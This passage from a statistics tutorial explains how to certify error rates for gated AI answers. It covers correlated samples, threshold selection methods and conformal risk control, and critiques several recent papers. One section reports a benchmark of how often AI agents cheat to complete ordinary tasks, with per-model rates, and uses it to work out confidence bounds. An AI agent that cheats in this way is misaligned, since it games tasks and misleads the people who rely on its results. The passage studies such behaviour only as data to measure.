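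Some accepted answers may be impossible to judge, perhaps because a customer's account has changed since the assistant answered. If the company drops these cases, its guarantee covers only the answers that experts can judge, and it may be tempted to drop awkward cases after seeing the results. Counting each of them as an error keeps the guarantee valid for all accepted answers, but uses up the errors that the plan allows. For evaluations of AI systems in general, Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, propose the stricter practice of deciding before the test what counts as a usable case and reporting the unusable ones as a result. They applied it to a simulated decision policy with 24 components, each tested under three levels of demand. Of the 72 combinations, 17 did not produce enough evidence to evaluate, mostly because faults cannot be observed in situations that a policy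 rarely enters. Scoring those 17 as fault-free would have counted missing evidence as good performance.

### When the cases are not independent

Every number in the tables is based on the assumption that the cases are independent. The easiest way to break that assumption is to ask for several answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a company draws 10 answers to each of 30 test prompts, and all 300 answers pass the gate and are right. If counted as separate cases, they satisfy the zero-failure test for 1%. But if the assistant always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, its true error rate is 5%, and the chance that none of the 30 prompts is a bad one is 0.95^30, or 21%. The company would therefore certify a gate with five times the target error rate about one time in five. With 300 separate prompts, the chance would be about one in five million. The 30 prompts support an upper bound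 no lower than 9.5%, and drawing more answers to each prompt can't lower it unless the company knows something about how errors vary within a prompt.

Repeated answers show how often the assistant fails on the prompts in the test, which is worth knowing if its answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next. They contain no information about other prompts.

Near-duplicate tasks cause the same problem and are harder to notice. A company might build 300 test invoices from 15 templates by changing the names and amounts. If the assistant misreads one layout, it will probably misread all 20 invoices that use it. At worst, the company has only 15 independent cases, and a test with no errors supports an upper bound of 18% on the error rate.

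Most real samples lie somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the overlap with the *intraclass correlation* ρ, which is the correlation between the errors of two answers in the same group. It is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if the answers in a group are always right or wrong together. With n answers in groups of m, the observed error rate varies as much as it would in an independent sample of size

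n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If 600 accepted answers come from 60 customers with 10 questions each, and the correlation ρ between errors on the same customer's questions is 0.2, the *effective sample size* is 600 / 2.8, or about 214. With no errors, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.5% to about 1.4%, and the gate no longer meets its 1% target.

The formula is useful for planning, but it does not preserve the exact guarantee, because it matches the variance of the error rate but not its whole distribution. It also needs a value for ρ, which cannot be estimated from a sample without errors. If all 600 answers are right, the data are the same whether errors would have come singly or in batches of ten. A cautious company would have to assume ρ = 1, which leaves 60 cases and a bound of 4.9%.

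A better solution is to draw the sample at random from all accepted answers. If the company draws 299 answers from a log of 100,000, the draws are independent for practical purposes, even though the log contains many repeat customers. The guarantee then covers the answers in that log, and it extends to next month's answers only if they are similar. Grouping is a problem when the company collects a few customers, prompts or templates and labels many answers from each.

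If the company can only get grouped data, it can treat each group as one case and use the share of wrong answers in the group as a graded loss. The bounds for graded losses then apply, with n equal to the number of groups. They limit the average error rate over groups, which can differ from the error rate over answers if some customers ask far more questions than others.

Zhu and Chang's evaluation shows how much an error bound can depend on what counts as a case. They ran 3,456,000 simulated episodes but did not count them as independent cases, because the simulator generated them from the same few components. One of their safety measures was how often the evaluator reported a fault in a component that had none. It made no false reports on the 20 components it could assess, which gives an exact 95% upper bound of 13.9%. Counting each combination of component and demand level separately gives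 54 cases without a false report and a bound of 5.4%. Zhu and Chang report the second bound only as a description, since the same component appears in the count up to three times. Both bounds are below their tolerance of 20%, but neither is low enough to certify an error rate of 1%, despite the millions of episodes.

Published upper bounds can also differ because some intervals are one-sided and others are two-sided. Zhu and Chang report an upper end of 16.8% for another measure, which had no events in 20 components. Their interval is two-sided, with 2.5% of the risk at each end, so its upper end is a 97.5% bound. A company that wants the top of a two-sided 95% interval to be at most 1% needs 368 error-free cases, instead of the 299 needed for a one-sided 95% bound.

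### A published rate near 1%

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, each averaged over 25 scenarios. These runs were not gated, but a company that lets such an agent work unchecked also accepts every run. If cheating is the only error that counts, the cheating rate is that company's error rate at 100% acceptance, so Astra's 0.8% looks like evidence for an error rate below 1%.

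The upper bound on the true cheating rate, given the observed 0.8%, depends on the number of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single run with cheating. The exact 95% upper bound for one error in 125 cases is 3.7%. The true total was probably higher, because 1.1% of 125 is not a whole number. With 4 cheating runs out of 500, the bound would be 1.8%. At an observed rate of 0.8%, about 6,900 independent runs are needed to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%.

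However, the runs are not independent, because five attempts at one scenario are much like ten answers to one prompt. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the tasks a company cares about, and an agent never cheated in any of them, the upper bound on its cheating rate in new scenarios would still be 11.3%, however many times Gray Swan repeated each one. If an agent that cheats in one scenario is more likely to cheat in others in the same environment, it may be fairer to count the 11 environments instead, which raises the bound to 24%. Faisal describes the tracker's own intervals as wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

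Assuming a random sample is also generous, because Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios themselves. Their benchmark is good at separating agents that rarely cheat from agents that often do, and the worst score in the table, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, is far too high to be explained by sampling error. To certify a 1% limit for GPT-6.2 Astra, a company would have to draw tasks at random from its own work. If the agent's true cheating rate on that work were also 0.8%, the company would need about 14,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of certifying the limit.

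## Choosing the acceptance threshold without losing the guarantee

The sample sizes above assume that the company fixed its threshold before it saw any labels, but most companies don't know in advance where to set it. A billing team that wants at most 1% errors would rather look at its labeled answers and pick the most lenient threshold that meets the target, since a stricter one sends staff unnecessary work. There are ways to do this without losing the guarantee, some of which require hundreds of extra labels and others none.

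### Searching and certifying on the same labels

Suppose the company labels 1,100 drafts, sorts them by score and computes the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate at every possible threshold. It keeps the most lenient threshold whose bound is at most 1%. Suppose also that the score does not predict errors and the true error rate is just over 1% at every threshold, so none should be certified. The chance of falsely certifying any given threshold is at most 5%, but the chance that at least one passes is about 13%.

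Lowering the threshold creates the same problem as checking repeatedly while new labels arrive. Answers join the accepted set one at a time, and each addition is another chance to pass by luck. The exact bound is valid for a threshold that the company would have reported whatever the labels turned out to be, but here the company reports a threshold because its labels happened to look good.

Many teams do much worse by skipping the bound and keeping the most lenient threshold whose *observed* error rate meets the target. The observed rate usually rises as the threshold falls, so the search stops near the 1% target. The true rate there is also close to 1%, and is about as likely to be above the target as below it.

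Brom and Weigang measured this in their December 2026 audit. Much of their data came from MASSIVE, a collection of short requests to a digital assistant, where a model had to pick the user's intention from five options. They treated 2,000 of these requests as the whole population, so they knew the true accuracy at every threshold. They then drew a calibration set from the 2,000 (usually 1,000 items, with replacement), used each rule to choose a threshold, and checked whether the accepted answers in the full population met the target accuracy. They repeated this 2,000 to 10,000 times per evaluation, and counted a guarantee as broken if the rule missed the target clearly more than 5% of the time.

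Choosing the threshold by observed accuracy violated the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test, a corrected procedure explained below, never did. On average, the uncorrected rule missed the target in 29% to 48% of draws, depending on the model, compared with 1.0% to 1.7% for Learn then Test. Some of the uncorrected rule's successes were easy, because in three of the 12 main comparisons the model was accurate enough to meet the target without a gate.

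Learn then Test was safer than the uncorrected rule but accepted fewer items. For Laya, an open decision model used as its developer released it, Learn then Test accepted 89 of every 1,000 items on average, compared with 277 for the uncorrected rule. For the commercial model Jev, the figures were 478 and 659. Brom and Weigang also counted a draw as a success when Learn then Test certified no threshold, which accounts for some of its successes. With 250 calibration items and a 99% accuracy target, none of the rules based on a bound certified a threshold, as expected, since certification requires at least 299 error-free cases. The uncorrected rule still returned thresholds, and missed the target in 50% to 65% of the trials.

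The audit's use of Learn then Test falls slightly short of what the theory requires, because the candidate thresholds came from the calibration data. The audit also drew calibration sets and future cases from the same population, and the guarantees often failed when the language changed or users made typing errors.

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) set their candidate thresholds on separate data, as the theory requires. Their models decided whether to let a message through or discard a document, on six datasets. Uncorrected rules exceeded the target error rate in about half of the settings, while Learn then Test, run at 90% confidence, exceeded it in 7.8%. They measured error rates on test sets of 250 to 1,050 items, with one calibration set each, so some of the excesses under both approaches are probably noise.

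### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, reduces the penalty for searching by testing only a few thresholds. It sorts the m labeled cases by score and computes the exact bound for the middle threshold. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to the more lenient half, and otherwise to the stricter half. Each round halves the range, so the search takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds.

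Each round uses δ/log₂ m in place of δ, so that the chances of failure over all rounds add up to δ. With 5,000 cases there are 13 rounds. At 95% confidence, each bound then has a 0.38% chance of failing instead of 5%, and the number of error-free cases needed for a 1% target rises from 299 to 554. The procedure returns the last threshold it tried and its bound. The user has to check that bound against the target, because the last threshold may not meet it.

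One example in the paper uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 93.5% of them correctly. With a target error rate of 1%, δ = 0.001 and about 5,000 labeled cases, the procedure found a gate that accepted 78% of the images. On about 5,000 new images, 0.92% of the accepted ones were wrong.

The gate did well, but the reported bound of 0.99% does not match the paper's formula. The gate accepted about 3,900 calibration images and made 31 errors (0.79%). The exact bound at δ = 0.001/13 is about 1.5%. A gate with a true error rate of 0.99% would make 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, so the data support a confidence level nearer 88% than 99.9%, even with no correction for the search. The other targets in the table show a similar mismatch.

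The proof also has a gap. In each round, it applies the binomial bound as if the threshold were fixed, then adds up the risks. That works for the first round, which always tests the middle threshold. But the next threshold depends on whether the middle one passed, and therefore on the labels. By the last round, the search could have reached almost any of the 5,000 thresholds, so it isn't obvious that counting only 13 risks is enough.

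One fix is to divide δ by m, the total number of candidate thresholds, as *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) does for signal detectors. With 5,000 thresholds, this raises the requirement to 1,146 error-free cases.

Another repair keeps the original correction but assumes that the company fixed the candidate thresholds in advance and that the true error rate never falls as the gate becomes more lenient. A threshold is good if its true error rate meets the target and bad if it doesn't. Every threshold stricter than a good one is then also good, so if a good threshold fails its test, the search moves to stricter thresholds and can never reach a bad one. Before the search can certify a bad threshold for the first time, every good threshold it has tried must therefore have passed and every bad one must have failed. Only one path through the search meets this condition.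 That path is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the labels and contains at most 13 thresholds, so the 13 risks still add up to at most δ.

The assumption about the error rate can be false, for instance if a model is most confident about a type of question it always gets wrong. In practice this seems to do little harm. In Brom and Weigang's 12 main comparisons, the procedure missed its target in at most 0.4% of draws. It was more often too cautious. For Jev in Portuguese, with a 99% accuracy target, it accepted 156 items per 1,000, while Learn then Test accepted 338. Researchers still use the procedure, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra.

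### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos and colleagues test a fixed list of candidate thresholds instead of searching for one. The billing company writes down the list before it sees any labels, say the 100 thresholds 0.900, 0.901 and so on up to 0.999. It then runs a separate hypothesis test for each threshold, computes an exact p-value, and certifies the threshold if the p-value is small enough.

The company needs a rule for "small enough" that keeps the chance of certifying *any* bad threshold on the list at or below δ. It can then pick whichever certified threshold it likes, even by looking at the same labels again, and will usually pick the most lenient one.

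The simplest rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With δ = 0.05 and 100 thresholds, each p-value must be at most 0.0005. A threshold with no errors must then satisfy 0.99^n ≤ 0.0005, which requires 757 accepted cases instead of 299. The correction is valid however the thresholds are related, but it is stricter than necessary here. Neighboring thresholds accept nearly the same answers, so a sample with unusually few errors at one threshold usually has unusually few at the next. The correction adds up the probabilities of being misled at each threshold as if these events never overlapped.

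*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the correction. The company tests its thresholds from strict to lenient, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Every threshold that passed is certified.

The guarantee holds because the company can't certify any bad threshold without also certifying the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of doing that is at most 5%. Which threshold comes first depends on the true error rates and not on the labels, so the exact bound applies to it. The argument doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily as the gate becomes more lenient. A poor order makes the procedure stop early, but the guarantee still holds.

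The table gives the number of accepted cases that a threshold needs for a 1% target at 95% confidence.

| Method | With no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance | 299 | 473 |
| Fixed sequence, at each threshold | 299 | 473 |
| Selection with Guaranteed Risk, 13 rounds | 554 | 770 |
| Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 757 | 996 |
| Bonferroni, 5,000 thresholds | 1,146 | 1,418 |

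A fixed sequence also saves labels because experts can start with the highest-scoring answers, work down, and stop once a threshold fails. With Bonferroni, they have to label every answer that the most lenient candidate threshold accepts.

The drawback is that the company must stop testing at the first threshold that fails. The strictest thresholds accept so few answers that they can't pass even with no errors, so a sequence that starts there ends immediately. The company can use older, unlabeled drafts to estimate how many answers each threshold will accept, and start at a more lenient one. If it starts where the gate accepts 299 answers, a single error still ends the sequence. With a true error rate of 0.2% at that threshold, there is a 45% chance that the company certifies nothing, although more lenient thresholds might have passed easily. If it starts at a threshold that accepts 628 answers,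 with the same error rate, the test allows two errors and the chance of stopping there falls to 13%. Starting later gives up only the strictest thresholds, which the company probably didn't want anyway.

Early stopping probably lowered the number of accepted items in one case from the audit. For the English version of Laya, tested in English with a 95% accuracy target, Learn then Test with a fixed sequence accepted 471 items per 1,000 on average. Selection with Guaranteed Risk accepted 694, despite its stricter bounds, because it can choose a looser threshold without first passing every stricter one. At a 99% target, Learn then Test accepted 56 items and Selection with Guaranteed Risk accepted 1.

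As a compromise, Angelopoulos and colleagues propose starting at several points in the list and dividing δ among them. With five starting points, each test uses a 1% significance level, and a threshold needs 459 error-free cases to pass. In their experiments, fixed sequences with one or several starts certified much more than Bonferroni did.

*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) used Learn then Test to decide when a language model may answer at once instead of reasoning first. It counted all questions generated from one template as a single case, which avoids the near-duplicate problem. With a 5% target, the open model Qwen3.5-27B answered 24.5% of 8,359 test questions directly, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. The 4B version could answer only 6.5% of the questions directly, and the 9B version none.

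### A separate certification split

The company can also avoid the problem by labeling two random sets of cases. It uses the first set to choose a threshold in any way it likes, and the second to compute a single exact bound at the full δ. The labels in the second set played no part in the choice, so the gate counts as fixed and the usual sample sizes apply.

Choosing the gate on a separate split takes extra labels. If the company uses 300 accepted answers to choose and then sees 299 more without an error, it has used 599, which is fewer than Bonferroni over 100 thresholds needs and more than a fixed sequence needs. But the guarantee then holds without a list of everything the company might have picked, which would be hard to write for a team that tried five prompts and three scoring methods before settling on a gate.

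The company gets only one attempt, though, because trying a stricter threshold on the same certification set after a failure would be searching again. So it should choose a threshold whose error rate on the selection set is comfortably below the target. A threshold with exactly 1% errors on the selection set has roughly an even chance of missing the target, and it will rarely pass even if it meets the target.

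Splitting also combines well with a fixed sequence. The selection set can supply the list of thresholds and a sensible starting point, and several thresholds can then be tested in order on the certification set without correcting for multiple tests. Messoudi and Mansar built their lists of thresholds this way. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a similar split for an object detector with three adjustable settings, where there is no obvious order from strict to lenient, so they learned one from data.

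### COIN and CIC

Two recent methods apply these bounds to answers from language models. Both mostly use scores based on the model's uncertainty, such as how much its answers to the same question differ in meaning. The target error rates in their main experiments are 5% or higher, well above the 1% that the billing company wants.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, choose the most lenient threshold such that the bound is within the target at that threshold and at every stricter one. They write that this avoids a Bonferroni correction. They are right if the company fixes the candidate thresholds in advance, because the rule then tests them in a fixed sequence. But their proof covers only the bound at one fixed threshold, not the search across thresholds.

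Taken literally, the rule also never certifies a threshold. A threshold that accepts a single correct answer has a 95% upper confidence bound of 95% on its error rate, so the strictest thresholds always fail, and any working version of the rule has to skip them. Elsewhere the paper describes the rule without the condition on stricter thresholds, which makes it the same uncorrected search as in the 1,100-draft example.

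On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, COIN with a target error rate of 15% kept 85% of the correct answers from the model Qwen2.5-14B. That was 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment, an earlier method, kept. The average error rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed below the target, but a 95% guarantee concerns how often the error rate on an individual split exceeds it.

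With Vicuna-13B and a 25% error target, COIN kept 92% of the correct answers using Hoeffding's bound but only 79% using the exact bound. Hoeffding's bound is looser, so it can't accept more answers. The difference must come from the scoring, because Wang, Duan and colleagues recorded a zero for every split in which the test error exceeded the target. To lose 13 points this way, the exact version must have exceeded the target in at least about 13 of the 100 splits. This could happen even with a valid 95% guarantee, because the error rate in each test half is only an estimate. When the calibration and test halves are the same size, a valid 95% bound leads to an excess in about 12% of splits. So we can't tell from this result whether the search did any harm.

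Dong and Shinnou's theorem for their method, CIC, is sound. It applies the Bonferroni correction to a list of thresholds fixed in advance. But the theorem does not cover their pseudocode, which takes every observed score as a candidate, uses the full δ for each one, and keeps the most lenient threshold that passes, even if stricter ones failed. Dong and Shinnou justify the missing correction by appealing to fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first failure.

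CIC's average error rates are mostly within the target. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, with a 5% target, the exact bound let Qwen2.5-14B answer 62% of the questions with an average error rate of 4.0%. But for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, with the same target, CIC found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%. A 95% guarantee allows about five thresholds whose true error rate exceeds the target in 100 splits, so this result suggests that the guarantee failed. The evidence is weak, because these gates accepted only about 4% of the answers, which makes each measured error rate noisy.

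Brom and Weigang's audit suggests that it usually doesn't matter much if a company keeps searching after the first failure. When they tried the same kind of search with the exact bound, the guarantee held in all 24 combinations of model, target and sample size that they tested. With the nearly identical Bayesian bound, it clearly failed in one of 190 evaluations, where the search missed the target in 5.5% of draws. The search also accepted more items on average than Learn then Test in 128 of the 190. The worthless score in the 1,100-draft example is an unfavorable case because every threshold there is slightly bad. With a useful score, most lenient thresholds are so bad that they have almost no chance of passing.

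A company can check its own exposure by running both searches on its calibration set and comparing the thresholds. Brom and Weigang proved that the two searches return the same threshold unless some threshold passes even though a higher one failed. Disagreement was often harmless in the audit, but it was dangerous when the search that kept going accepted far more answers than the one that stopped. In the three combinations where the share of accepted answers rose by more than ten percentage points, the more lenient threshold missed the target in 17% to 98% of the draws where the searches disagreed.

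## Conformal risk control and guarantees that hold on average

The methods above give high-probability guarantees. A guarantee that holds on average is weaker, but it can require fewer labels. The standard way to get one is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It builds on conformal prediction, a family of methods that dates from the late 1990s, and works for any bounded loss that never rises as a setting becomes stricter.

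### The rule and its proof

The number of accepted errors per query is a loss of this kind, because raising the threshold can only withhold more answers, which can remove accepted errors but not add any.

Suppose the billing company labels n past queries. Let A(t) be the number of accepted errors among them when the gate accepts scores above t. Conformal risk control chooses the most lenient threshold for which

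(A(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next query as an accepted error in advance. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the gate accepts nothing. The procedure guarantees that the next query ends in an accepted error with probability at most α.

The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine that the company already knew the next query and its label. Let t* be the most lenient threshold at which all n + 1 cases together contain at most α(n + 1) accepted errors.
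2. The order of the cases has no effect on t*. Under exchangeability, the next query is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so the probability that it is an accepted error at t* is at most α.
3. The company's own threshold leaves room for the next query to be an error, whether or not it is one. It therefore also satisfies the condition in step 1, and must be at least as strict as t*.
4. A stricter threshold can't create an accepted error, so the probability at the company's threshold is also at most α.

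The proof doesn't need independent draws, and only its last step relies on the loss never rising. The probability is over both the draw of the calibration set and the next query. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same point for the general theorem.

### Why 99 cases can be enough

If the sample contains no accepted errors, the condition becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. For a 1% target, the company needs at least 99 queries, and with 98 the gate accepts nothing. A high-probability guarantee at 95% confidence needs 299 queries. The conformal guarantee needs fewer only because it is weaker, since it holds on average.

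With 99 queries, the rule sets the threshold at the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer and accepts everything above it. To find that answer, experts can check the answers from the highest score down and stop at the first error. Suppose that no two answers have the same score and that the assistant is wrong far more than 1% of the time overall. The next query then leads to an accepted error only if its answer is wrong and scores higher than every wrong answer in the sample. The highest-scoring wrong answer among all 100 queries is equally likely to belong to any of them, so this happens with probability 1%, the most that the average guarantee allows.

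Individual gates vary widely, though. The company has a 37% chance of getting a gate whose true rate of accepted errors per query is above 1%. This happens when none of its 99 queries has a wrong answer scoring above the threshold where the true rate is exactly 1%, which has probability 0.99^99. The rate exceeds 2% for about 14% of calibration sets and 3% for about 5%. Half of all gates have a rate below 0.7%, which brings the average back to the target.

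Labeling more queries makes the gates more alike, but it doesn't make them exceed the target less often:

| Queries labeled | Accepted errors allowed by the average rule | Share of gates above 1% | One gate in 20 is above | Accepted errors allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% | 3.0% | cannot certify |
| 299 | 2 | 42% | 2.1% | 0 |
| 999 | 9 | 46% | 1.6% | 4 |
| 9,999 | 99 | 49% | 1.2% | 83 |

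Using the last column, the company can also search for the most lenient threshold without correcting for the search. The true rate never rises as the threshold rises, so the company can get a bad gate only if its sample has unusually few wrong answers above one score, the one where the true rate is 1%. Bates and colleagues' earlier work on risk-controlling prediction sets uses the same property.

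Real data show the same spread. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues outlined growths in medical images and set a 10% target for the share of each growth that the outline missed. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits exceeded the target, although some of the variation is noise from the 781 test images.

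Neither guarantee implies the other. The high-probability guarantee doesn't limit how high the error rate can be in the remaining 5% of gates, whereas an average rate of 1% means that at most a fifth of gates can have a rate above 5%. A vendor that calibrates separate gates for 500 customers might reasonably care about the average. But for a company with a single gate, a 37% chance of missing the target is hard to call a guarantee.

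### When a stricter threshold raises the error rate

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, applied the rule to language models that reason step by step. They sampled 16 lines of reasoning per question, took a vote weighted by a quality score, and used the winning answer's share of the vote as the success score. With 200 calibration questions, accepted errors per query were close to the targets on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, the gate withheld fewer than 5% of the answers, and 90.1% of the rest were correct, compared with 82% under simple majority voting. Withholding 5% of the majority-vote answers could have raised accuracy to at most 86%, so the weighted vote must account for some of the gain.

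Unlike accepted errors per query, the error rate among accepted outputs can rise when the threshold is raised. Suppose the billing gate accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, 6 of them wrong. The company then raises the threshold, and the gate withholds 100 more answers, all of them right. Accepted errors per query stay at 0.6%, but the error rate among accepted outputs rises from 1% to 1.2%.

Gu and colleagues showed that a gate improves accuracy only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to clear the threshold. For accuracy to keep improving as the threshold rises, wrong answers must also drop out at a faster rate than right ones at every threshold. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, right and wrong answers had similar scores, and withholding answers improved accuracy very little.

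Conformal risk control needs an average over all queries, while the error rate among accepted outputs is a ratio of two averages. A simple rewriting gets around this. The ratio is at most α exactly when E[error × accepted] − α × E[accepted] ≤ 0. Adding α to both sides gives a condition on the average of a single loss:

loss = 1{wrong and accepted} − α × 1{accepted} + α.

Here 1{ } equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is 1 for an accepted wrong answer, 0 for an accepted right answer, and α for a withheld answer. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among accepted answers is at most α. The gate that accepts 600 answers has an average loss of (6 + 400 × 0.01)/1,000, or 1%, and the stricter gate has an average loss of (6 + 500 × 0.01)/1,000, or 1.1%.

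Averaging this loss over calibration sets pools the answers from all the resulting gates, so gates that accept more answers get more weight. Suppose half of all calibration sets produce a gate that accepts 90% of answers, of which 0.5% are wrong, and the other half produce a gate that accepts 1% of answers, of which 40% are wrong. The error rate over all accepted answers is 0.93%, which meets a 1% target even though half the gates have a 40% error rate.

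The new loss also breaks step 4 of the proof, because it can rise with the threshold. When the threshold rises past a wrong answer, that answer's loss falls from 1 to α, but when it passes a right answer, that answer's loss rises from 0 to α. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that if the loss can rise, the rule's average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. In their example, each threshold's loss is independent of its neighbors', so with enough bad thresholds, one of them will look good by luck. The example is extreme, because neighboring thresholds of a real gate accept nearly the same answers.

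They also offer a repair that replaces each case's loss with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. This preserves the finite-sample guarantee, but here the gate would never accept anything. A right answer would always have a loss of α, because some stricter threshold withholds it. No case could then have a loss below α, so the average would always be above α after adding the extra error.

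Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, took a different approach and calculated how far the ordinary rule can miss. For m candidate thresholds fixed in advance, n independent cases and a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss exceeds α by at most

√( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2 √( 2n ln(2m) ) ),

provided that the strictest candidate meets the target. With 100 thresholds, this excess is 1.78 percentage points for 10,000 labels and 0.56 points for 100,000, which is still more than half of a 1% target. The company would need about 32,000 labels to get it below one point. The bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare errors, and Aldirawi and colleagues also give versions that take the variance into account. But they prove that for some losses the rule really does miss by an amount that shrinks only as √(ln m / n), so a better proof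 can't remove the problem in general.

The excess over the target is even larger for the error rate among accepted outputs, because the excess in average loss is divided by the acceptance rate. At 60% acceptance, an excess of 0.56 percentage points in average loss allows an error rate 0.93 percentage points above the target.

### Stability

A rule whose threshold barely moves when one case is removed should perform about as well on a new case as on the cases it has seen. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves a theorem based on this idea. It compares a full run of the rule on all n + 1 cases, including the next query, with runs that each leave out one case. The rule is β-stable if leaving a case out raises the loss on that case by at most β on average. By exchangeability, the next query is like any other left-out case. So if the full run has an average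 loss of at most α − β, the rule has an average loss of at most α on the next query. For a loss that never rises with the threshold, conformal risk control has β = 0, and the theorem gives the original guarantee.

For selective classification, Angelopoulos studied the rule that picks the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate is at most α. This is the uncorrected search that often missed its target in Brom and Weigang's audit. The audit's finding is compatible with a guarantee that holds on average, since a rule whose error rate averages out to the target can be expected to exceed it about half the time.

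The theorem requires a value for β. Sort the cases by score, and let K be the largest number of places that the threshold moves when one case is removed. For targets below 50%, Angelopoulos proved that

β ≤ 2(1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

At low targets, K is not small. Removing one wrong answer lets the rule accept roughly one more error, so the threshold moves down until the newly accepted answers use up that allowance. If 5% of the answers near the threshold are wrong and the target is 1%, the threshold moves about 1/(0.05 − 0.01), or 25, places. With 1,000 cases, the correction is then about 5 percentage points, five times the target. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 50,000 cases. The paper's accuracy bound also subtracts this correction without dividing it by the acceptance rate, which makes the bound look better than it is.

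A score that ranks answers badly can make the correction much larger. The threshold is most unstable when the error rate is close to the target α at every score, because the running error rate then stays near α all the way down the list, and one case can change the number of accepted answers from a few to hundreds. If 1% of answers are wrong at every score and the target is 1%, Angelopoulos's formula for 1,000 cases gives an upper bound on E[K] of only about 116, and the correction is 23 percentage points. If the score is equally uninformative but the error rate is well above the target, the threshold is more stable, because the running error rate soon moves away from α and stays away.

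Angelopoulos estimates β by the bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the calibration set and measuring the effect of leaving cases out. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimate was 0.006. Average accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and just above 90% with it. Learn then Test, run at 90% confidence, was much more conservative, as expected given its stronger guarantee. Angelopoulos concludes that the uncorrected rule is essentially safe in this example. A correction of 0.006 is small relative to a 10% error target, but it would use up more than half of a 1% target.

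The theorem holds for any sample size if β is known, but nobody has proved that the bootstrap estimate of β is high enough, so the corrected rule, as Angelopoulos ran it, has no finite-sample guarantee.

### Linear expectation constraints

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control*, claim a finite-sample guarantee on the error rate among accepted answers with almost no correction. Their method, LEC, accepts as many answers as possible subject to

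(errors among accepted cases + 1) / (accepted cases) ≤ α.

For a 1% target, this requires 100 accepted answers with no errors, or 200 with one error. The exact test at 95% confidence, applied at a single threshold, requires 299 and 473 accepted answers respectively.

The claim is false as stated. Suppose the score is unrelated to correctness and 2% of all answers are wrong. Then 2% of the accepted answers will be wrong at any threshold, twice the 1% target, so LEC should never accept anything. But the 100 highest-scoring calibration answers are all correct by chance 13% of the time. Counting lower thresholds that also pass by chance, LEC finds a threshold in about one calibration set in five.

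LEC's proof wrongly treats the calibration cases and the next query as interchangeable at the chosen threshold. They aren't, because LEC fits the threshold to the calibration cases alone. Conformal risk control does the same, but its proof compares the fitted threshold with t*, which depends equally on the calibration cases and the next query. This comparison requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises.

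With useful scores and large samples, the error may be too small to notice. Wang and colleagues tested LEC on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA with eight language models, 500 random splits and 4,000 to 5,000 calibration cases. Average error rates stayed within the targets, the lowest of which was 5%. At that 5% target, OpenChat-3.5 averaged 4.97% on CommonsenseQA, which suggests that nearly half of the splits were above 5%. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B kept 71.9% of its correct answers with LEC, compared with 62.4% under the exact bound. Much of this advantage is probably because LEC only has to meet the target on average, while the exact bound has to meet it with 95% probability.

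### A guarantee in the limit

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, recognize that the loss can rise with the threshold and claim only a large-sample guarantee. Their method builds on a proposal by Angelopoulos and colleagues in the original paper on conformal risk control. It accepts a threshold only if the calibration average meets the target there and at every stricter threshold, so a threshold that meets the target by chance in isolation doesn't qualify. As the calibration set grows, the observed averages converge to the true ones at all thresholds at once, and the error rate among accepted answers ends up at or below α, provided that the acceptance rate doesn't shrink to zero. The guarantee gives no bound for a calibration set of 1,000 cases, and Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether their version of the rule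 controls the risk in finite samples.

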